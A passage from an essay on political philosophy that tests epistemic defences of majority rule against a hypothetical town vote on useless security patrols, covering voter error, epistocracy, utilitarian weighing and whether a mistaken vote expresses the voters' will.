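Williams adds that a small margin is easy to lose. He calls self-interested proposals "Trojan horses" when their promoters present them as serving justice or the public good. The committed supporters of the patrols have an obvious motive to do something similar. A security firm that wants the contract will find more allies by talking about burglary than about its profits, and each conditional voter it persuades takes a vote from the other side.

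The best evidence that majorities can track something they care about comes from presidential elections in the United States. Almost everybody wants the economy to grow. Using survey data, Berger and Sales found in *Testing Epistemic Democracy's Claims for Majority Rule* that one extra percentage point of growth in after-tax income raised the odds that a respondent voted for the party in power by about 10–32%. When they controlled for whether respondents thought the economy had improved, growth no longer predicted votes, which suggests that it affects votes through people's beliefs.

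Those beliefs were fairly accurate. Their correlation with actual growth was 0.67, and none of the groups that Berger and Sales examined tended to mistake growth for decline. Berger and Sales estimate that if voters had held the same average view of the economy in every election, the popular vote would have gone the other way in five of the ten elections from 1980 to 2016. This is much better evidence than a theorem alone, although other assumptions give different numbers, and the thousands of survey answers provide only ten different growth figures because growth is the same for all respondents in a given year.

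But it concerns a different kind of knowledge from the kind voters lack in the patrol vote. Someone can see that incomes have risen without knowing why. Berger and Sales acknowledge this and argue that voters don't need to understand economic mechanisms to reward good results. That works if results mostly reflect what the government did. But suppose residents perceive crime perfectly and re-elect any council under which it falls. In the earlier example, a council that hired useless patrols after a spike would then win re-election about 97% of the time.

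### Measuring how well a democracy performs

Williams has a different objection to Berger and Sales, which is that the better candidate for growth may not be the better candidate overall, so a voter who correctly identifies the former may still choose badly. He thinks this is an instance of a general problem. To check whether elections are reliable, we would need to know which decisions are correct, and people who disagree about the decisions can't settle the matter by pointing to the election. He compares this to the invention of the thermometer, when chemists had to know the true temperature to trust a thermometer, but needed a thermometer they could trust to know the true temperature.

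Estlund has proposed using disasters as fixed points, since almost everyone agrees that governments should avoid famine, genocide and economic collapse. Williams replies that people disagree about which events belong on the list, and that an electorate might be careful when disaster threatens and careless otherwise. He prefers to revise judgments about procedures and outcomes together, using expert research on both, as chemists gradually improved their thermometers and measurements. But he warns that this is harder in politics, because people who read that their democracy works badly may vote less carefully and so make it work worse.

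Policies with no effect avoid some of this difficulty. Researchers can test whether patrols reduce burglary without asking how anyone voted, then compare the result with the vote. If they did this for a large set of ballot measures, chosen before anyone knew the results, they could estimate how often majorities adopt useless policies and reject useful ones. That estimate would be direct evidence on the fifth premise of the argument against the epistemic defence, but it would not cover questions about justice or policies whose effects nobody can measure.

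### What remains of the procedural defences

The fairness of majority rule doesn't depend on any of this, since May's four conditions hold however many voters are mistaken. A vote can also settle a dispute peacefully whether or not the winners are right.

Landemore (2009), in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, lists among the standard defences the idea that even a tyrannical majority oppresses fewer than half of the people. This argument is less secure than those above because it assumes that members of the majority don't harm themselves. A £20 charge is hardly oppression, but the patrols leave 80 of the town's 100 residents worse off, including 36 who voted for the scheme.

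### Would the knowledgeable decide better?

If mistaken voters are the problem, one possible remedy is to give power to people who know more, a system Brennan calls epistocracy. Farrell and colleagues mention two versions he discusses: an exam that people must pass to vote, and extra votes for university graduates.

The model gives this idea some support. Suppose a panel of criminologists decides about policies like the patrols, and all its members rely on the same research, which is misleading 10% of the time. The panel will be wrong 10% of the time, compared with 30% for the large electorate in the earlier example. But if the research were misleading 40% of the time, the electorate would do better. Dietrich's analysis applies to experts as well as to citizens, and a shared theory or data set can mislead a profession as a newspaper can mislead a town. Brown cites evidence that people with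 higher cognitive ability are more willing to give up a false belief after a correction, but he warns that they may acquire false beliefs just as easily.

A panel is also too small for individual errors to average out reliably. If three of nine members are committed to the patrols and each of the other six has a 20% chance of being mistaken, a majority votes for the patrols about 34% of the time. A large electorate with the same proportions would almost always reject them.

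Somebody would also have to choose the experts. Voters who believe in the patrols would tend to choose experts who agree with them. An exam might not select the right people either, because the committed supporters follow local politics closely and could do well in it.

| | Before the exam | Pass the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Committed supporters | 20 | 16 |
| Mistaken conditional voters | 36 | 18 |
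| Correct conditional voters | 44 | 33 |
| Result | Patrols win 56–44 | Patrols win 34–33 |

As intended, the exam raises accuracy among the conditional voters from 55% to 65%. But the patrols still win, because the exam can't detect people who understand the evidence and want the patrols anyway.

Estlund's objection applies even if the exam selects well. Knowing better than others what to do does not by itself give someone the right to rule. If people can reasonably doubt that a group is expert, its expertise won't justify its power over them. The objection has some force for the patrols, because the 36 mistaken residents would have to obey a panel that they think is wrong about burglary.

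Brennan doesn't think existing democracies do badly compared with other regimes. Public Seminar (2017) quotes him as saying that "the best places to live in the world are generally quite democratic". But democracies also have courts, a free press and competing parties, so their success isn't evidence for majority rule alone. He has suggested a scheme in which randomly selected citizens design a questionnaire and each voter's answers determine how much their vote counts. Landemore's 2018 response to Brennan describes this as still too elitist and unlikely to work.

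### Was the majority wrong at all?

The committed supporters got what they wanted, and the town as a whole is better off if each of them gains more than £80. The table gives one case above that figure and one below it, with gains measured after the supporters have paid their own £20.

| | Patrols worth a lot to supporters | Patrols worth less to supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to each of the 20 supporters | £100 | £30 |
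| Total gain | £2,000 | £600 |
| Total loss to the other 80 | £1,600 | £1,600 |
| Net effect on the town | £400 better off | £1,000 worse off |
| Result of the vote | 56–44 | 56–44 |

If a share m of the town is committed, the gains exceed the losses when each supporter gains more than (1 − m)/m times what each of the others loses. That multiple is nine when a tenth of the town is committed and about 2.3 when three tenths are.

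In the first case, the majority chose correctly by a utilitarian standard, but only by luck. The vote would have been the same in the second case, because it depends on how many people want the patrols, not how much they want them. The 36 mistaken voters weren't trying to please the supporters, and most of them probably didn't know that this was the scheme's only benefit.

The same gains are also possible without anyone making a mistake. The patrols cost £2,000 in all. In the first case, they are worth £120 to each supporter before the charge, so the 20 supporters could pay the whole bill at £100 each and still be £20 better off. In the second case, the patrols are worth only £50 to each supporter, so they could not pay the bill and still be better off. Whether supporters would pay the full cost themselves is therefore a rough test of whether a useless policy is worth having. It is rough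 because some supporters may be poor, and others may hope that their neighbours will pay.

The supporters' gain can be larger than the other residents' loss if they enjoy seeing guards on the street, but not if they work for the security firm and gain only from their wages. Even if the firm paid them the entire £2,000, they would be only £1,600 better off after paying their own charges, which is the amount the others lose. Since they also give up their time, the town as a whole is worse off.

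The mistaken voters may also benefit by sleeping better. If that is worth £15 to each of the 36, each loses only £5, and the total loss falls from £1,600 to £1,060. This still exceeds the supporters' gain in the second case. False reassurance probably should not count in full either, since people who think the guards will stop burglars may be less careful about locking their doors.

The conditional voters are still wrong by their own standard. Dietrich says that an option can be objectively correct when everyone has the same preferences, as when a group wants the cheaper of two day trips and disagrees only about which one is cheaper. The 80 conditional voters have the same preferences, but the town as a whole does not. An epistemic defence can explain why the 80 should pool their judgments, but it doesn't settle how to weigh their £20 against someone else's pleasure in seeing a uniform.

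### False beliefs and the voters' will

Even if the decision was a mistake, it might still be what the people wanted. Siscoe notes that some defences of democracy treat voting as a way of combining preferences, however people formed them. On these views, the result expresses the will of the majority because 56 residents preferred to have the patrols.

But the 36 mistaken voters wanted the patrols only as a means to fewer burglaries. Someone who boards a train because they wrongly believe it goes to Leeds has freely chosen that train, but they wanted to go to Leeds. The patrols have 56 supporters if we count what people chose, but 20 if we count what they would choose if they knew what the patrols do. Berger and Sales call it an "unwanted effect" when voting for something makes a person less likely to get the outcome they prefer. The mistaken voters suffer something close to this, since they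 would be £20 better off if the scheme they voted for had lost.

This distinction matters for Kelsen's argument that majority rule maximises autonomy because more people live under a decision they voted for. The argument holds if autonomy means living under rules one has chosen. But if it means living under rules one would endorse if one knew their effects, only 20 of the 100 residents have autonomy while the patrols continue, and 80 would have it if the patrols stopped.

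It would be dangerous, however, to replace the vote with a guess about what people would choose if they knew more. Almost any losing side can claim that better-informed voters would have agreed with it, and the surveys show how hard it is to tell committed supporters from mistaken ones. An official who cancelled the patrols on the basis of such a guess might discover that 50 residents wanted them regardless. It is safer to treat the vote as a real but conditional instruction. The council has equally good reason to hire the patrols, to find out whether they reduce burglary, and to put the question to the town again.
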